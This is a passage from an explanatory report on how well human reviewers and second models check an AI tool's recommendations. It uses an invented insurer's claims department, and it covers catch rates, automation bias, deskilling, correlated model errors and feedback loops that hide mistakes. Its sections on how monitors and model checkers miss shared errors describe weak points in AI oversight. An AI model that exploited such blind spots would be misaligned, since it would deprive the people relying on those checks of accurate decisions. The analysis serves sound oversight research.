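The function z converts a percentage into a number of standard deviations from the middle of a normal (bell-shaped) curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. A d′ of zero means the handler overrules right and wrong recommendations equally often. A higher c means she is more reluctant to overrule. The formulas rely on the simplifying assumption that suspicion follows a normal curve with the same spread for right and wrong recommendations.

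Four invented handlers show why the distinction matters:

| Handler | Catch rate | False-override rate | Sensitivity (d′) | Criterion (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 2% | 1.53 | 1.29 |
| B | 60% | 10% | 1.53 | 0.51 |
| C | 60% | 2% | 2.31 | 0.90 |
| D | 5% | 5% | 0 | 1.64 |

Handler B is no better than handler A at recognising errors. She catches twice as many because she overrules the tool more readily, which also leads her to reject five times as many correct recommendations. A manager could probably get A to behave like B with a memo telling staff to be more sceptical. To get A to behave like C, the manager would have to help her tell good recommendations from bad, for example with more time, better information or training. Handler D's occasional disagreements are no better than random, though they look like diligence in a monthly report. Whether the insurer should prefer A or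 B depends on how often the tool is wrong and what each kind of mistake costs.

*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) makes a related criticism of research on AI assistance, which tends to measure accuracy and how often people agree with the AI. A new screen design can shift a user's threshold, and so change the kind of mistakes she makes, without either measure showing it.

Real reviewers are not good at telling wrong AI recommendations from right ones. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) analysed ten datasets containing more than 41,000 decisions by 1,229 people, including dermatologists judging skin lesions and online workers trying to spot faked videos. In about a third of cases, the person's own judgement differed from the AI's. In these cases, people kept their own correct answer 80% of the time when the AI was wrong, but also kept their own wrong answer 66%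 of the time when the AI was right. Treating those figures as a catch rate and a false-override rate gives a d′ of roughly 0.43, well below that of any handler in the table except D.

That calculation is rough, since it averages across very different tasks and covers only cases in which the person had already disagreed with the advice. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that when someone's first judgement matches the advice, researchers cannot tell whether she relied on it. If she and the AI have made the same mistake, no disagreement alerts her to it. The claims handler also sees the recommendation before she has formed a view, so nobody should expect her to catch 80% of the errors.

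### Accepting too much, too little, or only what fits

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated output without adequate checking. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on the standard scale for suspected cancer, each with a suggested rating that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, but the researchers had made 12 of the remaining 40 wrong. Wrong suggestions misled even the most experienced radiologists, who gave the correct rating 82% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 46% of the time when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the figures were about 80% and 20%.

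Other experiments have found that people can also rely too little on a model. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey let people choose between a statistical model's forecasts and a human's, and paid them according to how accurate the chosen forecasts were. Those who had watched the model make mistakes were less willing to choose it, even when they had also seen it outperform the human.

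*Beyond AI advice* suggests that stubbornness accounts for much of this under-reliance. When people disagreed with the AI and the AI was right, they switched to its answer only 34% of the time. Berger and colleagues found that a second person, judging the same cases without seeing any advice, gave the AI's answer 71% of the time. The cases were evidently not too hard for most people, but those who had already answered were reluctant to change their minds. In one dataset, on fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 87% of the time and people alone 51%, barely better than chance. Accepting more of the advice would have made them more accurate, even if they never learned to tell when it was wrong.

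These results may conflict less than they seem. The radiologists saw the suggestion while they were deciding, whereas Berger and colleagues measured what people did when advice contradicted a view they had already formed. People may rely too much on advice they see before thinking about a case and too little on advice that contradicts their conclusion afterwards.

Selective acceptance means following advice when it fits what one already believes. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested for it in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), which reports three experiments in the Netherlands. In one, 904 people made a decision about teachers' contracts with the help of a prediction of each teacher's performance. They were more likely to follow the prediction when it matched a stereotype about the teacher's group, with no significant difference between predictions from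 an algorithm and those from a human expert. Another experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, did not reproduce the effect. It took place soon after a scandal over discriminatory algorithms in Dutch childcare benefits, which the researchers suspect had made officials more cautious. In the first two experiments, they also found no sign that people deferred more to an algorithm than to a human expert, which suggests that automation bias does not always occur.

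In signal detection terms, a selective reviewer has more than one threshold. Suppose a handler reads the plumber's report only when the customer writes fluent, confident letters, and otherwise just clicks "confirm". Her overall catch rate might still be respectable. To discover the problem, the insurer would have to calculate both rates separately for different groups of customers. That takes a large sample, because each group will contain few wrong recommendations.

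### What 106 experiments found

Because the errors run in opposite directions, a single experiment can make human-AI partnership look excellent or hopeless. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled the results of 106 experiments from 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone and the two together. Some tested several arrangements, giving 370 results in total.

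They mainly compared the combination with whichever of the two, person or AI, did better alone. To put different tasks on one scale, they used Hedges' g, which is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores, with a correction for small samples. The average was −0.23 (95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07), a small loss by the usual conventions. The combination did much better than people alone, with an average of 0.64 (0.53 to 0.74). The AI therefore helped people, but on average the stronger of the two would have done even better alone.

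The result depended heavily on which party was stronger. When people alone did better than the AI, the combination beat both, with a g of 0.46. When the AI alone did better, the combination fell short of it, with a g of −0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment that used the same design for different tasks:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
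| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

People who are good at a task may also be good at judging when to trust the AI. This is a problem for the insurer if it bought the tool because the tool decides claims more accurately than its handlers, since the experiments found losses in that situation.

The kind of task also mattered. Decision tasks, in which people chose among options or gave a number, showed a loss (−0.27, interval −0.44 to −0.10). Creation tasks, such as writing a text, showed a gain (0.19, interval −0.09 to 0.48), but it is uncertain because the interval includes zero and there were only 34 results. The difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. Paying or denying a claim is a decision task, while drafting the letter to the customer is a creation task, so the insurer might get better results from combining people and AI on the letter.

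None of this proves that the insurer should remove the handler. The experiments mostly measured overall accuracy, and Vaccaro and colleagues note that a reviewer who lowers average accuracy may still be worth having if she prevents rare but very costly errors. The results also varied greatly between experiments, so the pooled figure is a poor forecast for any particular workplace.

### Newer models

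The systems in those experiments now look old. Of the 370 results, 198 involved deep learning (neural networks with many layers) and 107 involved simpler models. The other 65 used no working AI, because the researchers made up its answers. Simpler models accounted for much of the loss, with a g of −0.59, compared with −0.02 for deep learning. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports that the 2022 and 2023 studies taken alone showed no overall effect. A reader in 2024 could reasonably have expected better AI to close the gap.

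Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the earlier review with experiments on generative AI, the kind that produces text or images. They found 1,955 results in 420 papers, almost none of which had been in the earlier review. People working with AI again did better than people alone, with a g of 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61), but again did worse than whichever of the two was better alone, with a g of −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18). The second figure is based on only 54 experiments, since most researchers had not measured the AI alone. Leaving out eight unusual experiments reduced the loss to −0.20.

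AI agents did most of the work for this second review, including finding the papers and extracting the numbers. Vaccaro and colleagues checked samples of 30 papers at each stage, which they call a sanity check. An AI model from another company matched 83% of the decisions about which papers to include. The review also includes only peer-reviewed papers, which take a long time to publish, so many of the models it covers were probably out of date by the time it came out. It is still the best available evidence that the earlier pattern was not limited to older, weaker AI.

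*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Ihsan Qazi and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a course in using AI. All of them could consult a language model's advice on six written cases. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in the advice on three cases. Those doctors averaged about 73% for their diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85% for the rest. The experiment was small, but it suggests that a fluent model can mislead people who have been taught about its weaknesses.

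### Do explanations help?

An obvious remedy is to show the reviewer the reasons for the system's recommendation. Gagan Bansal and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* by having people recruited online judge whether beer and book reviews were positive or negative and answer questions from the American law school admission test. An AI gave them advice, sometimes with an explanation, such as highlighting the words that had influenced it most. The researchers chose an AI about as accurate as the participants so that the people and the AI would have the most opportunity to correct each other's mistakes.

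The AI's advice improved people's accuracy, but explanations did not improve it further. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer, whether it was right or wrong. In signal detection terms, they raised the threshold for overruling the AI without raising people's sensitivity to its errors. Our handler can probably recognise this effect, because "gradual damage" sounds like a reason, and having a reason makes it easier to move on to the next file.

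Later studies mostly found the same. The 2024 meta-analysis found no significant difference between experiments with explanations and those without. *Beyond AI advice* covered 16 further arrangements with explanations, including Bansal's, and found no consistent improvement in people's ability to tell right advice from wrong. Dermatologists diagnosed skin cancer no more accurately when the advice came with an explanation.

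*AutoAnalysis* is evidence to the contrary, since it found that people gained more from generative AI when it gave explanations. But it measured that gain by comparing people using AI with people working alone. If the AI is usually better than the person, an explanation that makes her accept more of its advice will raise her score even if she has not examined the explanation. The finding is also a correlation across experiments that differed in many other ways, so the explanations may not have caused the larger gain.

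Firmer evidence shows that explanations can help when they make checking easy. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues ran five studies in which 731 people had to find the way out of a maze with help from a simulated AI. When the maze was hard and the explanation made a wrong answer easy to spot, people accepted fewer wrong answers. Difficult explanations helped much less, and people were more careful when they were paid more for being right. The researchers conclude that people weigh the effort of checking against what they could gain from it.

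This fits the handler's situation well. With only the label "gradual damage", she still has to read the plumber's whole report to check it. If the tool instead pointed to the sentence in which the plumber dates the leak, she could check the tool's conclusion against the report in ten seconds, whether or not the tool had used that sentence to reach it.

Feedback may matter as much as the explanation. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers in the 2024 meta-analysis and recorded which ones told participants the correct answer after each case. When participants got explanations but no feedback, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.31). When they got both, the combination tended to do better (g = 0.30), although the range of plausible values ran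 from −0.18 to 0.48. Only 24 results came from experiments that offered both, and no experiment directly compared giving feedback with withholding it. The support is thin, but the idea is plausible because people who never learn the right answer have little chance to find out which explanations to believe.

### From the laboratory to the claims department

The typical experiment in that re-analysis was a single session of about 30 cases, with no practice or feedback. The participants were often new to the task and had no career at stake. The insurer would benefit if trained, experienced staff handled recommendations better than these participants did.

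Training makes people better at the task itself, but it is less clear that it makes them better at handling advice. The veteran radiologists resisted bad suggestions more than the novices did, but not reliably. *Beyond AI advice* divided people by how well they performed alone and found no systematic difference in how strong and weak performers used the AI.

Incentives could help, as the maze studies showed, but a handler also has incentives from her employer, who counts her disagreements and the minutes she takes. She also gets little feedback on which of her decisions were wrong, even if she processes 40,000 claims in a year, because many wrong denials never come to light.

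Errors are also rarer at work than in the experiments. The AI was wrong about 23% of the time in the ten datasets, and 12 of the last 40 suggestions in the mammography experiment were wrong. The insurer's tool is wrong on 4% of claims. A participant who sees a bad answer every few minutes has a reason to keep looking for errors, whereas the handler may confirm dozens of good recommendations between mistakes. The experiments may well overstate how often she would catch one.

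Field studies have had mixed results. *Discretion in Hiring* (2018), by Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li, examined 15 firms that had introduced a job test for applicants to low-skilled service work. The test recommended whom to hire, and managers could overrule it. Managers who did so more often ended up with employees who left sooner, which suggests that these managers were usually mistaken or biased rather than better informed.

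Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova studied an American child welfare hotline in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020). Staff there saw a computer-generated risk score when deciding whether to investigate a report, but a technical fault had made some of the scores wrong. Staff were less likely to follow the faulty scores than the accurate ones, even though overruling the tool's recommendation could require a supervisor's approval. They didn't know about the fault, but other information from the call and from county records gave them grounds for doubt.

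The hotline staff are perhaps the best model for the insurer. They caught errors because they had independent information about the case, even though the procedure made it troublesome to disagree with a recommendation. The insurer's handler has the same kind of information in the plumber's report but has no time to read it.

### Losing the skill

A reviewer also needs to stay good at the job the AI has taken over. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why this is difficult in "Ironies of Automation" (1983), a paper about process plants and aircraft. Designers automate a task because they consider people unreliable, then leave people to do whatever they couldn't automate, which includes watching for failures and taking over when one occurs. But skills fade without use, and people learn when to apply their knowledge by applying it and seeing the result. An operator who has spent years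 monitoring a machine may be out of practice when it fails, which is likely to happen in unusually difficult conditions.

Bainbridge added that even a motivated person cannot watch a screen closely for more than about half an hour if almost nothing happens on it. She also argued that if a computer is given decisions because it makes them better than people can, people have no sound basis for checking them. She suspected that the automated plants of her time relied on the skills of operators who had once run them by hand, and that later operators would lack those skills. The insurer may have the same problem, because its current handlers learned to assess claims before the tool arrived and next year's recruits will not have done so.

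For decades the evidence came mainly from aviation and industry. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues published *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a study of doctors who examine the bowel with a camera. AI tools can highlight possible growths on the live video. Four Polish centres introduced such tools at the end of 2021 and then used them on some days but not others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the tools were introduced with those done without AI in the three months after.

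The study measured the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous. The rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795 patients) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) that remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. The result is more worrying because the doctors were experienced.

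The fall in the detection rate does not prove that the doctors had lost skill. The study was observational, so something other than AI may have changed between the two periods. The total number of examinations at the centres, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been more tired or more rushed. The detection rate with AI in the second period was 25.3%, also lower than the rate without it in the first. Since such tools normally help doctors find more growths, a busier schedule or a different mix of patients may explain part of the fall. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill acquired over thousands of examinations. The doctors may instead have paid less attention on days when no software was helping them.

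A randomized experiment supports the general concern, though its participants were students. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) gave some Turkish high school students a chatbot to use while practising mathematics. These students solved far more practice problems than students without the chatbot, but scored 17% lower than them on an exam where it was unavailable. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided the harm. A new claims handler who learns the job by confirming recommendations resembles the students whose chatbot gave them answers.

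To find out whether its staff are losing the skill, the insurer can use the same kind of blind check that it would use on denied claims. Each month, every handler would decide a small batch of claims with the recommendation hidden, and the insurer would track how often each handler agreed with senior staff. It should run the first batches before it switches the tool on, because it cannot measure its handlers' original skill afterwards.

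## How model errors and human errors combine

Once an insurer knows its handlers' catch rate and false-override rate, it can work out how many wrong decisions the handlers and the tool make together. Let m be the tool's error rate, c the catch rate and f the false-override rate. A final decision is wrong if the tool errs and the handler misses it, which happens on a share m(1 − c) of claims. It is also wrong if the tool is right and the handler overrules it, which happens on a share (1 − m)f. Adding the two gives the joint error rate:

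joint error rate = m(1 − c) + (1 − m)f

All the insurer's figures here are illustrative. Suppose the tool is wrong on 5% of claims, slightly more than the 4% assumed so far. Of 10,000 recommendations a month, 500 are wrong and 9,500 are right. Handlers with a false-override rate of 2% wrongly override 190 of the right ones. If they catch 80% of the wrong ones, they miss 100, and the total is 290 wrong decisions. If they catch only 30%, they miss 350 and the total is 540, so the review the insurer pays for adds 40 mistakes a month to the 500 the tool would make alone.

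Review reduces the number of errors only if it corrects more than it creates:

mc > (1 − m)f

Here that means 0.05c > 0.95 × 0.02, so the catch rate c must exceed 38%. The tool makes 19 right recommendations for every wrong one, so a handler must be more than 19 times as likely to overrule a wrong recommendation as a right one. The experiments on reviewers do not establish that she will be.

The same calculation is enough to compare the hypothetical handlers A to D. The table shows the results if the whole department worked like each of them in turn.

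| Department works like | Catch rate | False-override rate | Errors missed | Right decisions spoiled | Total wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handler C | 60% | 2% | 200 | 190 | 390 |
| No review | n/a | n/a | 500 | 0 | 500 |
| Handler A | 30% | 2% | 350 | 190 | 540 |
| Handler D | 5% | 5% | 475 | 475 | 950 |
| Handler B | 60% | 10% | 200 | 950 | 1,150 |

A memo urging scepticism that turned a department of As into Bs would cost the insurer about 600 extra wrong decisions a month.

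These totals count every mistake equally. If a missed error costs three times as much as a false override, the break-even catch rate falls to about 13%, and including handler A lowers the total cost of mistakes.

The condition is harder to meet when the tool is more accurate. At an error rate of 2.5%, the handler must catch 78% of the tool's errors to break even. Below about 2%, even a handler who caught every error would do more harm than good unless she also overruled fewer correct recommendations. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) points out that inspectors miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, so the handler's catch rate may fall as the tool improves.

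### Which errors the handlers catch

The formula is exact, but only if c is the catch rate on the tool's own mistakes. Suppose 8,000 of the month's claims are routine. The tool is wrong on 2% of them, and handlers catch 80% of errors in such claims. The other 2,000 are difficult, and the tool is wrong on 17% of them, while handlers catch 20% of errors. The tool's overall error rate is still 5%.

A manager who plants errors in a random mix of claims will measure a catch rate of 68% and expect handlers to miss 160 errors a month. Handlers will actually miss 304, because most of the tool's errors fall on claims that they also find hard. Their true catch rate is 39%, barely above break-even. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026), a theoretical paper on chains of AI checkers, similarly warns that a software checker can be excellent at catching random errors and poor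 at catching those of the model it checks, so developers have to test it on that model's own errors.

Risk analysts have made this kind of mistake for a long time. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, write that organisations often calculate a risk by multiplying the failure probabilities of components, then ignore the risk because the result is so small. Downer (2009), in *When Failure is an Option*, explains why this method is attractive. If each of two parts has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing, the pair seems to have a 1 in 100 million chance, and an engineer can claim this without testing the pair.

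Multiplying the probabilities of two failures gives the probability of both only if the failures are independent. When the European rocket Ariane 5 first flew in 1996, its guidance software produced a number too large for the computer to handle. The computer shut down, and its identical backup shut down for the same reason.

### The same average with a much worse month

At a 30% catch rate, the insurer makes 540 wrong decisions in an average month, or 5.4% of the total. If errors on different claims are independent, the standard deviation of the monthly count is √(10,000 × 0.054 × 0.946), or about 23. Almost every month would then have between 470 and 610 wrong decisions.

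Now suppose that one month in ten, on average, something causes the tool to fail on many claims at once. For example, a cold spell bursts pipes across the country, and the tool misclassifies the stained wood as gradual damage. In that month 23.4% of decisions are wrong (about 2,340), compared with 3.4% (about 340) in other months. The long-run average is still 5.4%, but the standard deviation of the monthly number of wrong decisions is about 600.

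Errors that tend to occur together because they share a cause are correlated errors. It takes very little correlation to produce this pattern. Between any two claims in the same month it is only about 0.07, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means that they always go wrong together. Statisticians express the effect as an effective sample size:

n(eff) = n ÷ [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

Here n is the number of claims and ρ (rho) is the average correlation between them. With 10,000 claims in a month and a correlation of 0.07, the effective sample size is about 14. That month's data therefore provide only about as much evidence of the tool's long-run error rate as 14 independent claims would.

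A run of good months is therefore weak evidence. With a 10% chance of a bad month each month, the insurer has a 28% chance of going a full year without one (0.9^12), and after such a year it would estimate its error rate at 3.4%. A risk register entry that gives only the average would also look the same whether or not the errors were independent.

### What makes errors shared

Before the insurer bought the tool, its claims handlers made different mistakes. One was too strict about water damage and another trusted invoices too readily, and across a department these errors partly cancelled out. A single model applies the same bias to every claim. If the home, motor and travel departments all use it, a fault in how it processes dates affects all three on the same day.

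Using separate tools helps less if they share a supplier. The motor and home tools from different providers may send their text to the same language model or look up repair costs in the same database, and the insurer may not know this.

The people who check the tool can also learn its errors. A new handler learns what a doubtful claim looks like from closed files, and the tool shaped most of the recent ones. She can pick up its errors even faster from the recommendation on her screen. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes an experiment in which showing people a score did not make their decisions more accurate and in some conditions widened the racial disparity in those decisions. The participants anchored on the score and so reproduced the model's pattern. A handler who has learned from the tool in these ways will miss the errors it makes most consistently.

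Even models from unrelated providers have similar faults. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Picking at random from the three wrong options would have produced a match 33% of the time. In a second dataset of 349 models and 12,032 questions, pairs that were both wrong agreed 42% of the time, compared with about 13% by chance.

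Models from the same company or built on the same underlying design agreed more often. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. A buyer who chooses the two best models on the market may therefore get less independence than they hoped for. Some of the agreement may arise because, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge, certain wrong answers are closer to the truth and better models are more likely to give them.

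In a simulated job market, 20 firms each used a randomly chosen model to pick a quarter of the applicants for interview. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with about 0.3% if the firms had chosen independently. Some of those applicants may have suited none of the jobs, but a householder who applies to one insurer after another for cover could likewise be refused by all of them.

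### A second model as a checker

If an insurer distrusts its handlers' catch rate and buys a second model to check the first, the second may miss errors that both models make. When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade other models' answers, it marked shared mistakes as correct and so overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself.

A claims decision has only two options, so two models that are both wrong always agree. The insurer therefore needs to know how often they are wrong together. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) studied this in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* by asking models which of two replies was better and comparing their choices with trusted answers. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies, were right 91% to 93% of the time. But the correlation between their errors averaged 0.56, and they were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent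 models would be. By the formula for effective sample size, the three provided about as much evidence as 1.4 independent models.

A correlation of 0.56 between their errors would make a checker much less useful to the tool's users. Suppose the tool and the checker are each wrong on 5% of 10,000 claims a month. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 0.05 × 0.05 of claims, or 25 a month, and the checker would dispute the tool's other 475 errors. If each has an error rate of m and their errors have a correlation of ρ, the share of claims on which both are wrong is m² + ρm(1 − m). At a correlation of 0.56, that is about 291 claims a month, so the checker would dispute only 209 of the tool's errors.

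The checker would also dispute 209 correct recommendations. Even so, half of the disputed claims would contain an error, compared with one in twenty claims overall, so handlers would have good reason to read those files closely. The danger is in the claims on which the models agree, because 291 of them would contain errors and a handler who sees two matching outputs has even less reason to open the file.

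Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between the leading models and smaller ones that anyone can download, but the smaller models were right only about 66% of the time. A checker that inaccurate would dispute about 258 of the tool's 500 errors and nearly 3,200 of its correct recommendations, which is more than the handlers could investigate. The researchers' voting panel of strong and weak models was less accurate than the three leading models on one set of questions and more accurate on another.

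Adding more models to a panel brings little improvement. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another. The nine were worth about 2.2 independent votes. The majority was right on 72.0% of questions, and the best single model on 71.8%. On two other sets of questions, the best single model beat the majority. Even when all nine agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time. Kohli deliberately included many questions that divide human readers, so a panel might do better on straightforward claims.

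Other studies also found that different models make correlated errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of three companies' models on 568 questions, although some of the answers may have been in the models' training data. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports correlated errors even between language models and a different kind of model built for judging.

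The best evidence for using a second model comes from Song (2026), *When Does a Second Model Help*. Song planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code and text written by a language model. Two reviews by the same model, each in a fresh session, found 42.7% of the errors. When a model from another company did one of the two reviews, the pair found 56.7%. However, the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by the stronger outside model, so the gain may have come from that model's ability rather than from combining different models. A cheaper outside model was no better than the original at checking. The experiment was small, and Song could not verify all the records of the original model's reviews.

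Before paying for a checker, the insurer can run both the tool and the checker on claims that senior staff have already decided and count how often both are wrong on the same claim. The sample has to be fairly large, because a tool with a 5% error rate makes only about 50 errors in 1,000 claims.

### When the records hide the errors

An insurer with no better measure may judge the tool by how often handlers confirm its recommendations. If handlers catch 30% of the tool's errors, they confirm 9,310 correct recommendations and 350 wrong ones, so the monthly report shows 96.6% agreement even though the tool is right only 95% of the time. The agreement rate would fall to 95% if handlers made no mistakes and rise to 100% if they confirmed everything.

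Agreement rises as checking gets worse, so using it to judge the tool can create a feedback loop. A manager sees agreement rise, concludes that the tool has improved, and cuts the time for each claim from two minutes to one. Handlers then catch fewer errors, and agreement rises again. If the provider also retrains the tool on confirmed decisions, the 350 missed errors become training examples of correct decisions. A reviewer who never overrules a machine known to make errors is not checking its recommendations. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) suggests comparing how often reviewers overrule a machine with the machine's measured error rate.

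A different loop begins with the claims the insurer denies. Suppose it denies 2,000 claims a month, 300 of them wrongly, and 30 of those customers appeal and win. Its records show an error rate of 1.5% on denials, but the true rate is 15%. In a 2017 paper on predictions in bail decisions, Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues called this the selective labels problem. A court can find out whether defendants commit another crime only if it releases them, and a bank can find out whether applicants repay a loan only if it lends to them.

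The insurer's missing outcomes bias the tool toward denying claims. Audits mostly find wrong payments, so the known errors make the tool look too generous. A provider that adjusts the tool to fix those errors will make it stricter. The stricter tool will produce more wrongful denials, which nobody counts, and leave fewer paid claims from which it could learn to correct them.

Some organisations have outcome data but record the wrong outcome. Kroll and colleagues describe an American health care model that used the past cost of patients' care to measure how ill they were. Less had been spent on Black patients than on other patients with the same conditions, so the model underestimated Black patients' needs, even though its developers had been explicitly concerned about bias. Aich and Burch (2023), in *Looking Inside the Magical Black Box*, add that companies too often fail to follow up the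 outcomes of their decisions and keep using the same inputs and processes.

### Perrow's two conditions

Feedback loops are also one of the warning signs in a well-known theory of industrial accidents. In 1979, much of the reactor core melted at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. *Accidents, Normal*, an encyclopedia entry on the theory, attributes the accident to four failures, each of which the operators could easily have handled on its own. Three had happened before, and the fourth was in a newly installed safety device. Together, the four failures produced readings that were correct but misleading, and the operators made the accident worse by following their training.

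The American sociologist Charles Perrow studied this accident and others like it, and in *Normal Accidents* (1984) he identified two properties that make a system vulnerable. Interactive complexity means that parts of the system can affect one another in ways nobody planned and operators cannot immediately understand. Tight coupling means that a change in one part quickly affects others, leaving little time or slack to intervene. Perrow argued that a system with both properties will eventually have an accident that nobody could have foreseen or prevented, and he called such accidents "normal".

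*Accidents, Normal* lists signs of each property, and several apply to the insurer:

| Property | Sign | Does the insurer have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity | Parts that can fail from one cause | Yes, every handler relies on the same model |
| Complexity | Feedback loops | Yes, confirmed decisions return as evidence of accuracy |
| Complexity | Indirect information | Yes, managers see agreement, not accuracy |
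| Complexity | Limited understanding | Yes, nobody can fully explain a recommendation |
| Tight coupling | Work cannot wait | No, most claims can wait a few days |
| Tight coupling | Only one method works | No, as long as handlers can decide claims without the tool |
| Tight coupling | Little slack in staff | Depends on how many handlers the insurer keeps |

The insurer is complex but loosely coupled. The encyclopedia entry puts universities and welfare agencies in the same group. AHRQ, the American government's agency for health care quality, says many health care organisations are complex in Perrow's sense but only hospitals are tightly coupled. Taken strictly, Perrow's theory does not predict an unavoidable accident at the insurer. If someone finds the wrong denials, the insurer can correct most of them with a payment and an apology.

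*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) cites an argument by Maas that even narrow AI applications are prone to normal accidents, partly because they are opaque and interact quickly. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) likewise argues that giving AI a larger role makes a system harder to understand. Both arguments give stronger reasons to think a system is complex than to think it is tightly coupled, at least for a claims department where a person confirms every decision.

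However, coupling can tighten without anyone planning it. If handlers spend two minutes on each claim, the insurer needs only two or three of them to confirm nearly 500 claims a day. If deciding a claim without the tool takes 20 minutes, the insurer needs about 24 handlers for the same number of claims. An insurer that has cut its staff to three can no longer switch the tool off, even after it discovers the recommendations are wrong.

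Perrow concentrated on failures, but a system can also cause harm when every part works as specified. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, give the example of the Mars Polar Lander. When the spacecraft's legs unfolded during its descent, they produced a signal that the software registered as a landing, so it shut down the engines. The legs and the software both worked as their designers intended. The insurer's tool may likewise meet a contract that allows 5% errors, and its handlers may meet their target of two minutes a claim, while the two together produce 540 wrong decisions a month.

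### Whether the insurer can design in slack

Dulac and colleagues accept Perrow's two properties but think he was too pessimistic about them. Perrow argued that safety measures add complexity and so make accidents more likely. They reply that this is mainly true of redundancy, or adding backups. Designers can also simplify a system, loosen its coupling or remove a hazard. Air traffic controllers, for example, divide the sky into sectors and keep aircraft far enough apart to leave time to correct a mistake. Designers can also equip a ship with lifeboats without predicting every way it might sink.

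The insurer could apply the same idea by holding every denial letter for two working days. *Accidents, Normal* treats deliberately designed buffers as a sign of tight coupling, since loosely coupled organisations tend to have buffers by accident. The claims department once had an accidental buffer, because letters sat in a tray until somebody posted them. A deliberate delay can still work, though customers with valid denials would wait longer for an answer.

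Redundancy is less dependable. A second reviewer or a second model may fail for the same reason as the first, as Ariane 5's backup did. Downer adds that a redundant system needs something to decide between its parts, which becomes a new point of failure. If two models disagree about a claim, the insurer again has to rely on a handler who has two minutes to review it.

The order of the checks matters too. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated error checks on American food aid in which cases flagged by the AI received no ordinary review afterwards. If a reviewer failed to correct a flagged case, the error stayed. These failures hurt the combined system more than the AI's failures to flag errors, because ordinary reviewers could still find the errors the AI had missed.

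Some researchers put more faith in how an organisation behaves. Studies of high-reliability organisations, such as aircraft carriers and power grids, looked at how they avoid accidents despite the dangers. *Organizing for Reliability* attributes their safety record to backups, technology and a culture in which everyone pays attention to what they may be missing. *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* (Dietterich, 2018) argues that people and AI must together function as such an organisation in high-risk uses. Dulac and colleagues object that the organisations in the original studies were loosely coupled and well understood by their staff. The insurer is loosely coupled too, but its handlers cannot explain the tool's recommendations.

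In the bad month, the insurer makes about 110 wrong decisions each working day. If somebody notices the problem on the first day of the cold spell, the two-day hold can stop most of the wrong denials from reaching customers. The nightly test on closed claims would not detect the problem, because the model has not changed and none of those claims came from the cold spell. To detect it, somebody would have to decide a few of the new claims without the tool.

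## Four organisational failures traced step by step

The claims insurer is invented, but real organisations have had similar problems. The Cigna, Zillow and Deloitte Australia cases are documented well enough to trace from the system's output to its consequences, although the parties still dispute important facts. A fourth case, involving OpenAI, is useful only for its timing.

### Cigna's bulk denials

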